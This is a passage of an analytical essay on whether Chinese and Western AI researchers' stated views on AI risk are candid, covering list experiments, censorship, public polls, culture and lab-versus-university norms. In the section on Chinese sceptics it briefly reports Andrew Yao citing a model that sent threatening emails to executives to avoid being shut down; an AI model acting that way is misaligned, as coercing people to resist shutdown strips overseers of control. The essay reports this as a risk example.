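2. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them they supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.11.
3. The other group saw the same three names and Vladimir Putin's. The average was 1.92.
4. Chance alone decided who saw which list, so support for the first three politicians should have been about equal in both groups. Putin's name therefore accounted for the difference, 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, which means that about 81% supported him.
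5. When the researchers asked about Putin directly, 86% said they supported him. The gap of five points is an estimate of how many people only claimed to, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

Somebody who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether Putin is one of the two, but somebody who answers "four" has accepted every item, so researchers choose lists that few people would accept or reject in full. For a Chinese survey on trust, for example, *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) put neighbours and the police on the same list as drug users.

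The survey covered 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018, soon after the country removed presidential term limits. The table shows the share who expressed trust or support.

| Question | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Support for removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

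The figures on the term limit leave out people who chose a neutral answer to the direct question. The list experiment suggests that only 44% of them supported the change, so many probably opposed it without saying so. People who answer "neutral" in a Chinese survey may sometimes be hiding an opinion.

Other estimates vary widely. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online in China and found gaps of 16 to 22 points on standard questions about support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang report that an earlier experiment by Wenfang Tang, using face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, found a gap of only 4 points on trust in the central government. They suggest that the different survey methods may explain part of the contrast, and that the question may have become more sensitive since Tang asked it.

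### How large the effect is

List experiments can also produce a gap when nobody is hiding anything. Frye and colleagues tested for this by replacing Putin with people whom Russians had no reason to fear criticising. In March 2021, 56% of respondents said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, but the list experiment put his support at 34%. Russians had little reason to fake support for a dead Cuban leader, so the gap more likely arose because people undercount more as a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. They conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, although their list experiments put him 10 to 20 points lower.

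Deflation could also explain part of the Chinese gaps, but it does not easily explain why they differ so much by topic. In Russia, it was larger for popular figures such as Castro than for a less popular politician, Pavel Grudinin, whereas in the Chinese results, the term limit had the least support and the largest gap. Nicholson and Huang used a different list for that question, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people really were more guarded about the term limit than about trust in their local government.

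Researchers also disagree about whether fear is the reason. Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, found that Chinese participants' positive feelings about the state carried over into how they judged television, which suggests that the feelings were genuine. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, so the wish to make a good impression may explain some of the gap. *In Search of Self-Censorship* measures caution differently, by how often people skip questions about their government. People in many authoritarian countries skip these questions no more often than people in democracies, but skipping is more common in countries without competitive elections for the top office, such as China.

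AI researchers are among the groups most likely to falsify their answers. Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, studied a national survey that was under way in Shanghai in September 2006, when the Party leadership suddenly removed Chen Liangyu, the city's popular Party secretary. Interviewers spoke to 119 residents before the news and 281 after it. Agreement with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong" rose sharply after the news. But people were also less happy and more cynical about the legal system, so Jiang and Yang infer that real support had fallen.

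The effect was strongest among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users and state employees, and a professor of AI at a Chinese public university probably belongs to most of these groups. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, reviewed four Chinese studies and found that people of higher social standing refuse fewer sensitive questions but falsify more of their answers. A high response rate among experts is therefore not evidence that they answered honestly.

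Still, all these experiments were about loyalty to the government. Jiang and Yang argue that people have less reason to lie when a question has no single "right" answer, and extinction from strong AI was probably such a question in 2021. Zeng and Sun think their results reflect respondents' original thoughts because people did not yet discuss strong AI widely at that time. Fear of the state is therefore a poor explanation for the 68% who saw an existential risk, and the way the team found its respondents is a better one.

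### Which risks are safe to discuss

By 2026 China's leaders had said much more about AI, and their statements made some criticisms riskier than others. According to the New York Times report in The Star, officials promote AI as an engine of the economy. Censors have suppressed posts about self-driving car crashes that drew wide attention online, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. This gives researchers a reason to sound more optimistic than they are, and to avoid discussing the failures of Chinese products in particular.

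Loss of control is different, because Xi Jinping has warned that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". He may have meant something milder than a machine that nobody can switch off, but a scientist who warns of such a machine can still quote him. A scientist who objects to police cameras has no similar statement to quote. Extinction may therefore be safer to discuss than state surveillance, though it sounds far more alarming. Job losses seem to fall in between, since the state news agency has announced a plan to deal with AI's effects on employment.

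If this is right, Chinese researchers will understate their concern about surveillance and accidents but will have little reason to hide a fear of losing control of AI. That fits Zhu's review of Chinese articles on AI ethics, which rarely discussed the state's own use of AI and mostly took their examples of misconduct from foreign companies. Those articles were signed, so their writers had more reason for caution than anonymous respondents have.

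Corvino and Li's 2024 survey of students provides a partial test of whether fear of the authorities affects answers. The students had given their WeChat IDs, so they had reason to doubt that their answers were anonymous. They still ranked surveillance first among their concerns about AI, ahead of existential risk, which was supposedly the safer answer. Any such fear should have lowered the share who chose surveillance, so the true share was probably at least as high.

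The test is weaker than it looks, though, because the option did not mention the Chinese state. A student could have chosen it while thinking of data collection by companies or surveillance by a foreign government. A question about facial recognition by the Chinese police might have produced a very different result. The ranking shows that Chinese respondents will name surveillance as a problem in general terms, but not whether they would criticise a particular agency.

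An answer that agrees with official policy may still be sincere. About 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, which is also what someone afraid to disagree would say. But Corvino and Li cite two polls in which 82% and 70% of American adults, who had no reason to fear that government, supported regulation too.

Comparisons between groups within China have a further problem. If experts falsify their answers more than other people do, that may explain part of any difference between the two groups. Li and colleagues found that Chinese people who benefited from social welfare programmes trusted local officials more in ordinary survey data, but this link disappeared or even reversed in data from a list experiment. They warn that the direction of such a bias is hard to predict. AI specialists in both of the earlier Chinese surveys were less worried than other respondents,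 and a stronger incentive to praise AI could account for some of that difference.

### Warnings given in Chinese

Logogram collected warnings about AI from Chinese scientists, mostly given in Chinese and never promoted abroad. They are strong evidence against some people's suspicion that Chinese scientists warn about AI only to reassure foreigners. The warnings mainly influenced Chinese opinion, since these scientists are among the most authoritative people that interested members of the public will have heard on the subject.

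Even so, scientists may not speak candidly to a domestic audience, because it includes their employers and the Party. But when official pressure favours enthusiasm about AI, a scientist who gives a warning probably has some reason other than that pressure. Praise is much weaker evidence of what a scientist thinks. For the same reason, older warnings are more convincing than recent ones. Huang wondered in 2015 whether people would meet "angels or devils", nine years before the Party leadership called for systems to oversee AI safety. A scientist who says much the same today may only be following the leadership.

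Logogram reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who want to appear farsighted, and argues for more suspicion when their interest in safety is recent or shallow. Zhou Bowen's public interest in safety is more recent than Huang's, but his laboratory does a lot of safety research, which takes far more resources than giving a speech.

What these scientists leave out is harder to interpret. In Logogram's accounts of Huang and Zhou, neither man discusses the state's use of AI to watch its citizens. They may be avoiding the subject or may find advanced AI more interesting. Many Western researchers who write about AGI also say little about police cameras.

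### Pressure in Western laboratories

Western researchers have reasons to hold back too, though theirs mostly concern colleagues and funders. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who bring up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at a leading AI company said academics felt unable to discuss such ideas for fear of losing funding. One professor said people in universities assume that anyone who isn't criticising an idea doesn't know enough about it.

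Inside the leading companies, the pressure seems to be the opposite. Participants who worked there said that their leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will be able to do. Participants also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. A survey of Western academics could therefore understate fear of advanced AI, and interviews at the companies could overstate it.

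The London survey contains inconsistent hints that employers influenced the answers. Respondents in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. But they were more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%), according to O'Donovan and colleagues. People trying to protect an AI company's reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that the technology is overhyped.

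Anonymity should reduce fear of ridicule more than fear of the state. Colleagues never see the answers, but respondents in China may suspect that the authorities can see what they type into an online form. Anonymous surveys are therefore probably more trustworthy in the West than in China on politically sensitive subjects such as surveillance. The difference is likely to be smaller on extinction, and could even be reversed if Western academics are so used to avoiding the subject that they avoid it in private too.

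### A study that could separate these effects

To separate the effect of who answers a survey from the effect of what they feel able to say, a research team would have to vary both at random. It could start with a sample of researchers who had recently published AI papers in Chinese or English, sorted by where they work. The team would invite a random half to a survey about AI's dangers and the other half to a survey about AI research, then ask both groups the same questions. If the first group were more worried, the team would know that the advertised subject had attracted worried people, and how much this had raised the level of worry in the results. It could also pick a random few hundred of the people who did not reply and try much harder to reach them, by offering payment and writing in their own language.

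To measure candour, the team would ask some respondents directly about a worry and give others a list experiment. The topics would include human extinction, surveillance by the respondent's own government, and a harmless topic to check whether the list method itself lowers the figures. Suppose 40% of Chinese researchers said directly that they worried about surveillance, and the list experiment gave 45%. If the list experiment also gave a figure for the harmless topic 10 points below the direct answers, the share of researchers hiding a worry about surveillance would be closer to 15 points than 5.

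Something like this may have happened in Russia. Frye and colleagues found that list experiments and direct questions in 2021 gave similar figures for support of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, mostly a little over 20%. They note that his true support could have been higher, because list experiments had understated support for Castro.

Results from both countries would show where people were holding back. If researchers in China are afraid of the state, many should be hiding worries about surveillance, but few should be hiding worries about extinction. If researchers at Western universities are afraid of ridicule, they should be hiding worries about extinction. Including Chinese-born researchers who work abroad would help show whether people speak more freely after leaving China.

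The main obstacle to using a list experiment is the number of people it needs. With about 1,600 respondents, the Russian estimates had a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many people, or about 6,400. The 300 or so researchers in China who answered the London survey would give a margin of about 23 points, which is too wide to detect most of the gaps that list experiments have found in China.

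A cheaper alternative would be to use the timing of political events, as Jiang and Yang did. A team could ask a new random group of Chinese researchers the same few questions every week, and compare the answers from just before and just after a leader says something new about AI. If reported fear of losing control of AI jumped within days of a speech like Xi's, with no news about the technology, the speech would be the most likely cause. It might have persuaded some researchers and only made others feel freer to speak, so the team would also need to run a list experiment in the same weeks to separate the two effects.

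## Explanations from political culture

If a well-designed survey were to find that Chinese researchers are more hopeful about AI than Western ones, a popular explanation would be that researchers share the mood of their country. Writers attribute China's optimism to the government's development goals, trust in a strong state, decades of fast modernisation or traditional philosophy. Most of their evidence is about the general public and may not apply to the people who build AI.

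### What the public polls asked

The best-known figures for the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 69% in China and 35% in the United States, come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In China, 10% of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so about 21% must have thought the two were balanced or had no opinion.

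The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from the university's institute for human-centred AI, republishes the results. Ipsos and Stanford are therefore the same poll on this subject, though commentators sometimes cite them as two. The table's figures for the two Ipsos statements are Stanford's, as reported in an essay in the magazine Asterisk and in openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*.

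| What respondents said | Dates | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (Melbourne and KPMG) | November 2024 to January 2025 | 69% | 35% |
| Products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks" (Ipsos) | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | over 85% | under 45% |
| Products and services using AI "make me excited" (Ipsos) | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 84% | 38% |

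The Chinese figures probably overstate the enthusiasm of the whole population. Stanford HAI warns that the online Melbourne survey may include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. At least 64% of the Chinese respondents reported some training in AI or a related field, which can hardly be true of the whole country. But the differences between countries remained after the Melbourne team adjusted for age and education, and a gap of 34 points is too large for sampling alone to explain.

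The polls give stronger evidence that people in China are hopeful about AI than that they are unafraid of it. In the Melbourne survey, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI. In the Ipsos survey, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, while nervousness in both was below 50%, compared with 52% worldwide. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans did, but found no such difference in their fears. An explanation of Chinese attitudes therefore has to account for much more hope and perhaps only slightly less fear.

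### AI as a means of development

One argument depends on three assumptions: the state treats AI mainly as a means of development, researchers share this aim, and people who share it give less weight to AI's dangers.

The first assumption is largely correct. In 2017 the government published a plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how ministries, provinces and cities then competed to fund the technology. Chinese companies received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016. In August 2025 the government announced its "AI+" plan, which aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the New York Times report in The Star. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasts this state planning with the private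 investment that drives American AI.

However, development has never been the state's only aim. Singer and Sheehan find that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. From 2020 to late 2022, the leaders believed that China had largely caught up with the United States, so they fined technology companies and wrote strict rules for algorithms. The release of ChatGPT then convinced them that China had fallen behind, and they gave up some control to help companies catch up.

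The best evidence that researchers share the state's aim is their response to the draft rules for generative AI that the internet regulator published in April 2023. The draft required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. Chinese scholars and researchers organised roundtables and wrote articles suggesting how to soften it, while companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published that July, reflected many of the experts' suggestions. But no developer could have met the original standard, so even a researcher who was very worried about AI could have objected to it.

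The third assumption, that people who want development worry less, fits the evidence worst. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, at least two-thirds of those who saw an existential risk still wanted China or someone else to develop strong AI. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen both run state-backed laboratories, and Logogram chose them because they are among the most vocal on safety. If dependence on the state made scientists play down risks, the heads of such laboratories should be among the quietest.

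It is also unclear why a development goal would make Chinese researchers less worried than American ones. Five American technology companies expect to spend a combined $700 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to openDemocracy. A researcher in California whose salary and shares depend on that investment has at least as strong a reason to believe in AI as a professor in Beijing with a state grant.

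### Chinese scholars who doubt the boom

Some Chinese experts who accept the goal of development doubt that the current rush into AI serves it. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collected their objections from Chinese media, speeches and journals. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that provinces were duplicating one another's projects and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". (He has a professional interest in saying so, because he thinks the fashion for large models has pushed aside the basic research he favours.)

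Economists have different doubts. Cai Fang, who studies labour at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that gains from technological progress do not trickle down into employment. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares AI to the Solow paradox, the observation that companies invested heavily in computers for years before the investment showed up in productivity statistics. Others argue that AI benefits business owners and not workers, or that the obsession with it has distracted from other technologies, such as blockchain.

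Officials have also voiced doubts. In April 2025, the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China said that large models still had far to go before they could serve as tools of production. In July, Xi Jinping noted that local governments kept proposing the same few kinds of project, including AI, and asked whether every province should pursue them.

This scepticism makes it harder to describe Chinese elites as uniformly enthusiastic, but most of it isn't fear of AI. Tan, Wu and Xi worried about waste or disappointing results. Someone who thinks large models are overrated may be less afraid of losing control of them. Fu also includes Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who do have fears about advanced AI. In June 2025 Yao spoke of "existential risks" from large language models, and gave the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid a shutdown.

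Fu overstates the scepticism about large models when he calls it the "prevailing consensus". The survey he cites dates from March 2023, before Chinese companies had released their own chatbots, as he acknowledges in a note. A few weeks later, 86% of respondents to Zeng's survey on the pause letter expected large models to have a positive effect on society. Fu's examples show that respected scientists and economists could criticise the AI boom in public in 2024 and 2025, at least when they presented it as inefficient.

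### Trust in a strong state

Another explanation is that people in China expect the state to restrain AI, so they think even very capable systems will remain manageable. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster. New York Times reporters found parents who let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful.

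The Melbourne survey gives this explanation some support. In China, 69% of respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient, although 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, so at least 36% were both concerned and satisfied with the safeguards. Only 49% knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so at least 20% thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any such rules. This suggests a general confidence in whoever is in charge.

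Other countries show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. In Singapore, 81% trust their government to do so, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. Unusually low trust in America may therefore explain as much of its contrast with China as unusually high trust in China does. Rising incomes or some other common cause may also increase both trust and optimism, without either producing the other.

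Trusting the state to regulate a toy is very different from trusting it to prevent loss of control of AI. The state has a lot of practice at making companies obey but, like everyone else, has none at regaining control of a machine more capable than its operators. China's leaders have long promised to keep AI "controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment notes that for years the context suggested they meant national security and China's sovereignty over the technology. The rules they wrote for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 mainly protected the Party's control of information. In September 2026 Thorbecke still judged that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

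Even if the state only needs to stop companies before they build such a machine, officials would have to recognise the danger in time and accept falling behind a rival. When they felt behind in 2023, they loosened their rules. Beijing also has no authority over laboratories in California, so even a Chinese researcher with complete faith in the Party could fear what an American company might build.

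Chinese AI researchers may not have much faith in the state. In the 2019 international survey, researchers who had studied in China trusted the Chinese government only slightly more than the American group trusted its own, and their average rating was below the middle of the scale. Most of the Chinese group probably worked abroad, and people who leave may trust the state less than those who stay. Still, the result gives little reason to think that faith in the state makes Chinese researchers much calmer about AI than their American colleagues.

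China's political system could make the public calmer about AI even if people did not trust that system. Censors remove some bad news about AI. China also does not allow independent labour unions, which have been among AI's most vocal critics in the West, so a Chinese taxi driver who fears for his job has no such group to join. In 2024, drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis and wrote that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". Their message spread widely online but did not stop the driverless taxis.

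### Growth, layoffs and the "last bus"

Many Chinese scholars and entrepreneurs told The New York Times that people in China expect AI to bring further gains because they have seen technology and rapid growth transform their lives within one lifetime. The technology writer Afra Wang described her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly over her flat. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres by 2025, according to Asterisk.

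If recent growth makes people hopeful about AI, people in other fast-growing countries should be hopeful too. Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries for a 2021 paper that Brauner and colleagues summarise. Excitement was dominant in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while worry was dominant in the United States, Canada and Australia. This pattern fits the argument, although the survey did not include China. But worry can also increase in a fast-growing country. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in India, the most of any country in the Ipsos survey.

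Modernisation also hurt many people in China. According to the Asterisk essay, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial northeast. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Their work units had also provided housing, medical care and schools, so they lost more than wages. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

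The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the attitude that resulted as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they believe that anyone left behind will get no help. People once rushed to learn English, and later computer programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. Someone who signs up for such a course out of fear looks like an enthusiast, and may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. Asterisk argues that the usual survey questions can't distinguish fear from enthusiasm.

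Asking people whether they would support a pause that applies to everybody might distinguish those who rush to adopt AI only because others are doing so, who should welcome it, from real enthusiasts, who should oppose it. Corvino and Li asked a similar question in their 2024 student survey. Since 80% expected AI to do more good than harm and 35% supported a worldwide pause, at least 15% must have given both answers. These students were hopeful about AI but did not want it developed as fast as possible. The survey does not show whether they supported a pause because they feared falling behind.

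Comparing regions within China would be a better test. People in Liaoning, in the northeast, and Guangdong, which contains the Pearl River Delta, live under the same government and share much of the same philosophical heritage, but their families had very different experiences of the 1990s. If memories of modernisation shape attitudes to AI, people of the same age, income and education should answer questions about AI differently in the two provinces. If they don't, the explanation would look much weaker.

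The argument has two further problems when applied to researchers. First, they have benefited from modernisation. Even a scientist from Shenyang has reached a university or a technology company, so the layoffs may have affected researchers less than they affected the public. Second, many researchers are too young to remember the layoffs. A 30-year-old engineer in 2026 was born in 1996 and knows about them mainly from relatives.

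The same history can also make people cautious. The openDemocracy essay describes meetings with successful middle-aged technology entrepreneurs who remembered hunger and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. Their greatest fear was that China could return to poverty and disorder if society adopted AI too slowly or too fast.

### Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought

The most ambitious explanation is philosophical. One of its best-known defenders is Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, who edited a 2021 collection of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers. In her account, Confucian and Daoist thinkers see humans as part of a single order with heaven and earth rather than as masters of nature, and they regard constant change as normal. Someone who starts from these ideas does not assume that humans are supreme, and so might see a machine more intelligent than people as one more kind of being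 to live with. Buddhism, which extends moral concern to all sentient beings, could lead to a similar view.

This is a serious philosophical position, and at least one leading AI scientist, Zeng Yi, has applied something like it in his principle of "symbiosis" between people and AI. But Zeng also signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk, which is evidence against the claim that people who hold these ideas find intelligent machines less threatening.

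The explanation also treats a varied culture as uniform. Zhu found that Chinese scholars disagree about whether humans should come first. Chinese schools also teach Marxism, which offers its own reasons for welcoming new technology. The openDemocracy essay traces Chinese faith in machines to Marxist historical materialism, popular science books for children, and science fiction about China becoming a superpower. Huang and Gao's 2021 paper on AGI draws more on Nick Bostrom's work than on Confucian thought.

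Confucian thought, which values harmony and restraint, can supply reasons for keeping powerful machines under supervision as easily as reasons for calm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an American group that visited China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control. One member drew on both Western and Confucian traditions to provide a philosophical framework for the talks.

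Hardly anyone has tested the explanation directly. Comparing China with one Western country is not enough, because the two also differ in income, media and government. In one such comparison, Brauner and colleagues asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, recruited by convenience, to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, as the cultural explanation predicts. But their overall judgement of AI followed their ratings of risk and benefit about equally closely (standardised coefficients of −0.46 and +0.48), while the Germans' judgement followed benefit about twice as closely as risk (+0.72 and −0.34). If Chinese philosophy taught people to disregard danger, risk should have mattered less to the Chinese group than to the Germans, but it mattered more. The samples are too small and unrepresentative to settle either point.

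Larger surveys provide little support for the philosophical argument. Brauner and colleagues report that a 2025 study of 20 countries included standard measures of national culture, such as individualism, but found that age, sex, education and similar factors explained most of the differences in attitudes to AI. Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, tied with China at the top of the Ipsos ranking for excitement. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points in China, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. Ancient philosophy can't explain such fast changes, though it might still explain part of the difference between countries.

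A fairer test would be to compare Chinese researchers with each other. They could answer a survey on whether they see humans as one part of a larger order, and then on how dangerous they think AI is. If those who agreed more strongly with the traditional idea were less worried than colleagues of the same age and speciality, that would be good evidence for Song's argument.

### Whether researchers share the public mood

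All four arguments predict that researchers in China and the West will differ in roughly the way their publics do. If researchers differed much less than their publics, that would mean the national mood has little influence on them, whatever caused it.

AI experts in the United States are much more optimistic about AI than the American public, so the public's pessimism is a poor guide to what they think. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked both groups about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. These gaps of 40 to 50 points are wider than the 34-point gap between the Chinese and American publics in the Melbourne survey.

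People who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it, which probably makes AI researchers everywhere more optimistic. Researchers' views also depend less on the consumer products that shape public opinion. The New York Times attributed part of China's enthusiasm to free chatbots, driverless taxis and AI assistants inside everyday apps. These products could easily make the Chinese public more optimistic about AI without affecting researchers, who already know what it can do.

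Subtracting percentages doesn't work for comparing the two gaps, because Western researchers are so positive. If 87% of them are favourable, Chinese researchers can't be 34 points more favourable. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of a favourable answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the share who give it. In the Melbourne survey they were 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2, in China and 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, in the United States. The Chinese odds were about four times as high.

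A national effect of the same strength would produce a much smaller gap among researchers. In the 2024 University College London survey, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and about 8% of those who named a country worked in China. If researchers in China had four times the odds of giving that answer, about 96% of them would have done so, compared with 86% of the others. If national mood made no difference, both figures would be about 87%. The sample is probably large enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not give the figure for China.

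A result close to 87% would be strong evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers simply adopt the attitudes of people around them. Political culture could still matter if something else offset its effect, for instance if the survey had mostly reached Chinese researchers familiar with Western debates. A result close to 96% would be harder to interpret, because pressure to sound positive about AI could raise the figures for both researchers and the public.

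The evidence about specific dangers mostly goes against the national-mood explanation. In 2019, researchers who had studied in China rated AI safety and critical failures at least as important as the American group did, and in 2023, those who had studied in Asia did not give lower probabilities of extinction. The Asian group was slightly more optimistic about the overall outcome, which fits the explanation, but "Asia" includes many countries besides China.

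Most of these respondents had probably left the countries where they grew up, so they may no longer have shared the mood there. But the Chinese-educated group seems to have kept its greater trust in governments and companies after moving. If growing up in China had also made them much less worried about AI, some of that difference should have remained too, but the 2019 ratings of importance show almost none.

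## Explanations from professional norms and working conditions

OpenAI and Princeton operate under the same government but reward their employees for different things. If researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, see AI's dangers differently from university researchers, some of the apparent gap between China and the West could come from comparing people with different jobs.

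### Frontier labs and universities in the West

The best evidence of such a divide comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025. Seven participants worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one of them. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

The main subject was whether AI that does AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to AI that could do research by itself. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. A former company researcher thought people inside the labs were more confident because they had seen earlier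 objections proved wrong.

The company researchers all discussed the subject regularly at work. Academics, for whom raising it was professionally risky, had often given it little thought.

The two groups were closer on how serious the risk was. Twenty of the 25 participants put automated AI research among the most serious risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Some of the academics apparently thought an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous but doubted it would happen soon, or at all.

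These groups are small, and the counts are rough. The first author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude helped sort participants into some of them. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such AI for internal use, while the main text reports half of the 20 who clearly addressed a similar question. The interviews also can't show that working at a lab changes people's minds, since believers often move there from universities.

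There is much less evidence about China. Only one participant, the professor who described scepticism on Weibo, is identified as working at a Chinese university, and that account did not cover what university colleagues thought. The professor personally showed little scepticism, predicting that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" and worrying that researchers would become irrelevant.

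Participants from Europe, particularly Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism, and one PhD student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative, but if it is right, Silicon Valley is the outlier, and Chinese researchers seem unusual only when compared with people who work there.

### Matching people by job

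Field and colleagues interviewed nobody from a Chinese frontier lab. Their American company researchers differ from the Chinese professor in both country and job, so comparing them can't show which of the two explains a difference in their views.

Differences in who takes part in a survey can produce a large gap between countries even if country has no effect on researchers' views. Suppose that in both China and the United States, 60% of frontier-lab researchers and 30% of academics worry about an intelligence explosion. If the American sample were 80% lab researchers and 20% academics, and the Chinese sample were 20% lab researchers and 80% academics, 54% of the American respondents would be worried, compared with 36% of the Chinese respondents.

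A fair comparison would match academics with academics and lab staff with lab staff, preferably of similar age and seniority. It would also match famous, outspoken scientists, such as Huang Tiejun in China and Yoshua Bengio in the West. The results would show that jobs matter more than country only if views differed more between labs and universities within each country than between the two countries within each kind of job. The University College London survey could provide the data on academics, since most of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations and about 300 worked in China.

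### Building products

The Chinese professor also called companies there "very application oriented", and Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, described them similarly. In a 2025 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he said that Chinese entrepreneurs talked much less than Western ones about when AGI would arrive and cared more about useful products, profit and technological self-sufficiency. CNBC (2026) links the focus on applications to American chip controls and the rush to catch up. It also reports that Robin Li, the head of Baidu, once predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034.

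Such a focus could easily affect which risks researchers think about. A team that builds a system for inspecting factory parts has to worry about missed defects but has no practical reason to consider whether AI might redesign itself. Researchers' views could also influence their focus, because people who think AGI is far off have good reason to build products instead.

This account fits DeepSeek badly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that consumer and business products were by-products of pursuing AGI, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed-door meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?") (Li and Wen, 2026). He would not work on video generation because he thought it had little to do with intelligence. He set prices to recover hardware costs in ten months, although he believed customers would use about as much at twice the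 price.

A founder who wants investors to be patient has a reason to talk this way, but turning down easy revenue is better evidence than a slogan. The record seems reliable in outline. Li and Wen report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it. However, Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that published a transcript, warns that the transcript came from speech recognition and that neither Liang nor the company had verified it.

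### Following a leader

Most Chinese labs are trying to catch up with American ones. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that Liang began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. It also describes meeting technicians who were building models with Anthropic's coding tool, even though China blocks it. Huxiu's transcript puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips or their equivalent, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs have.

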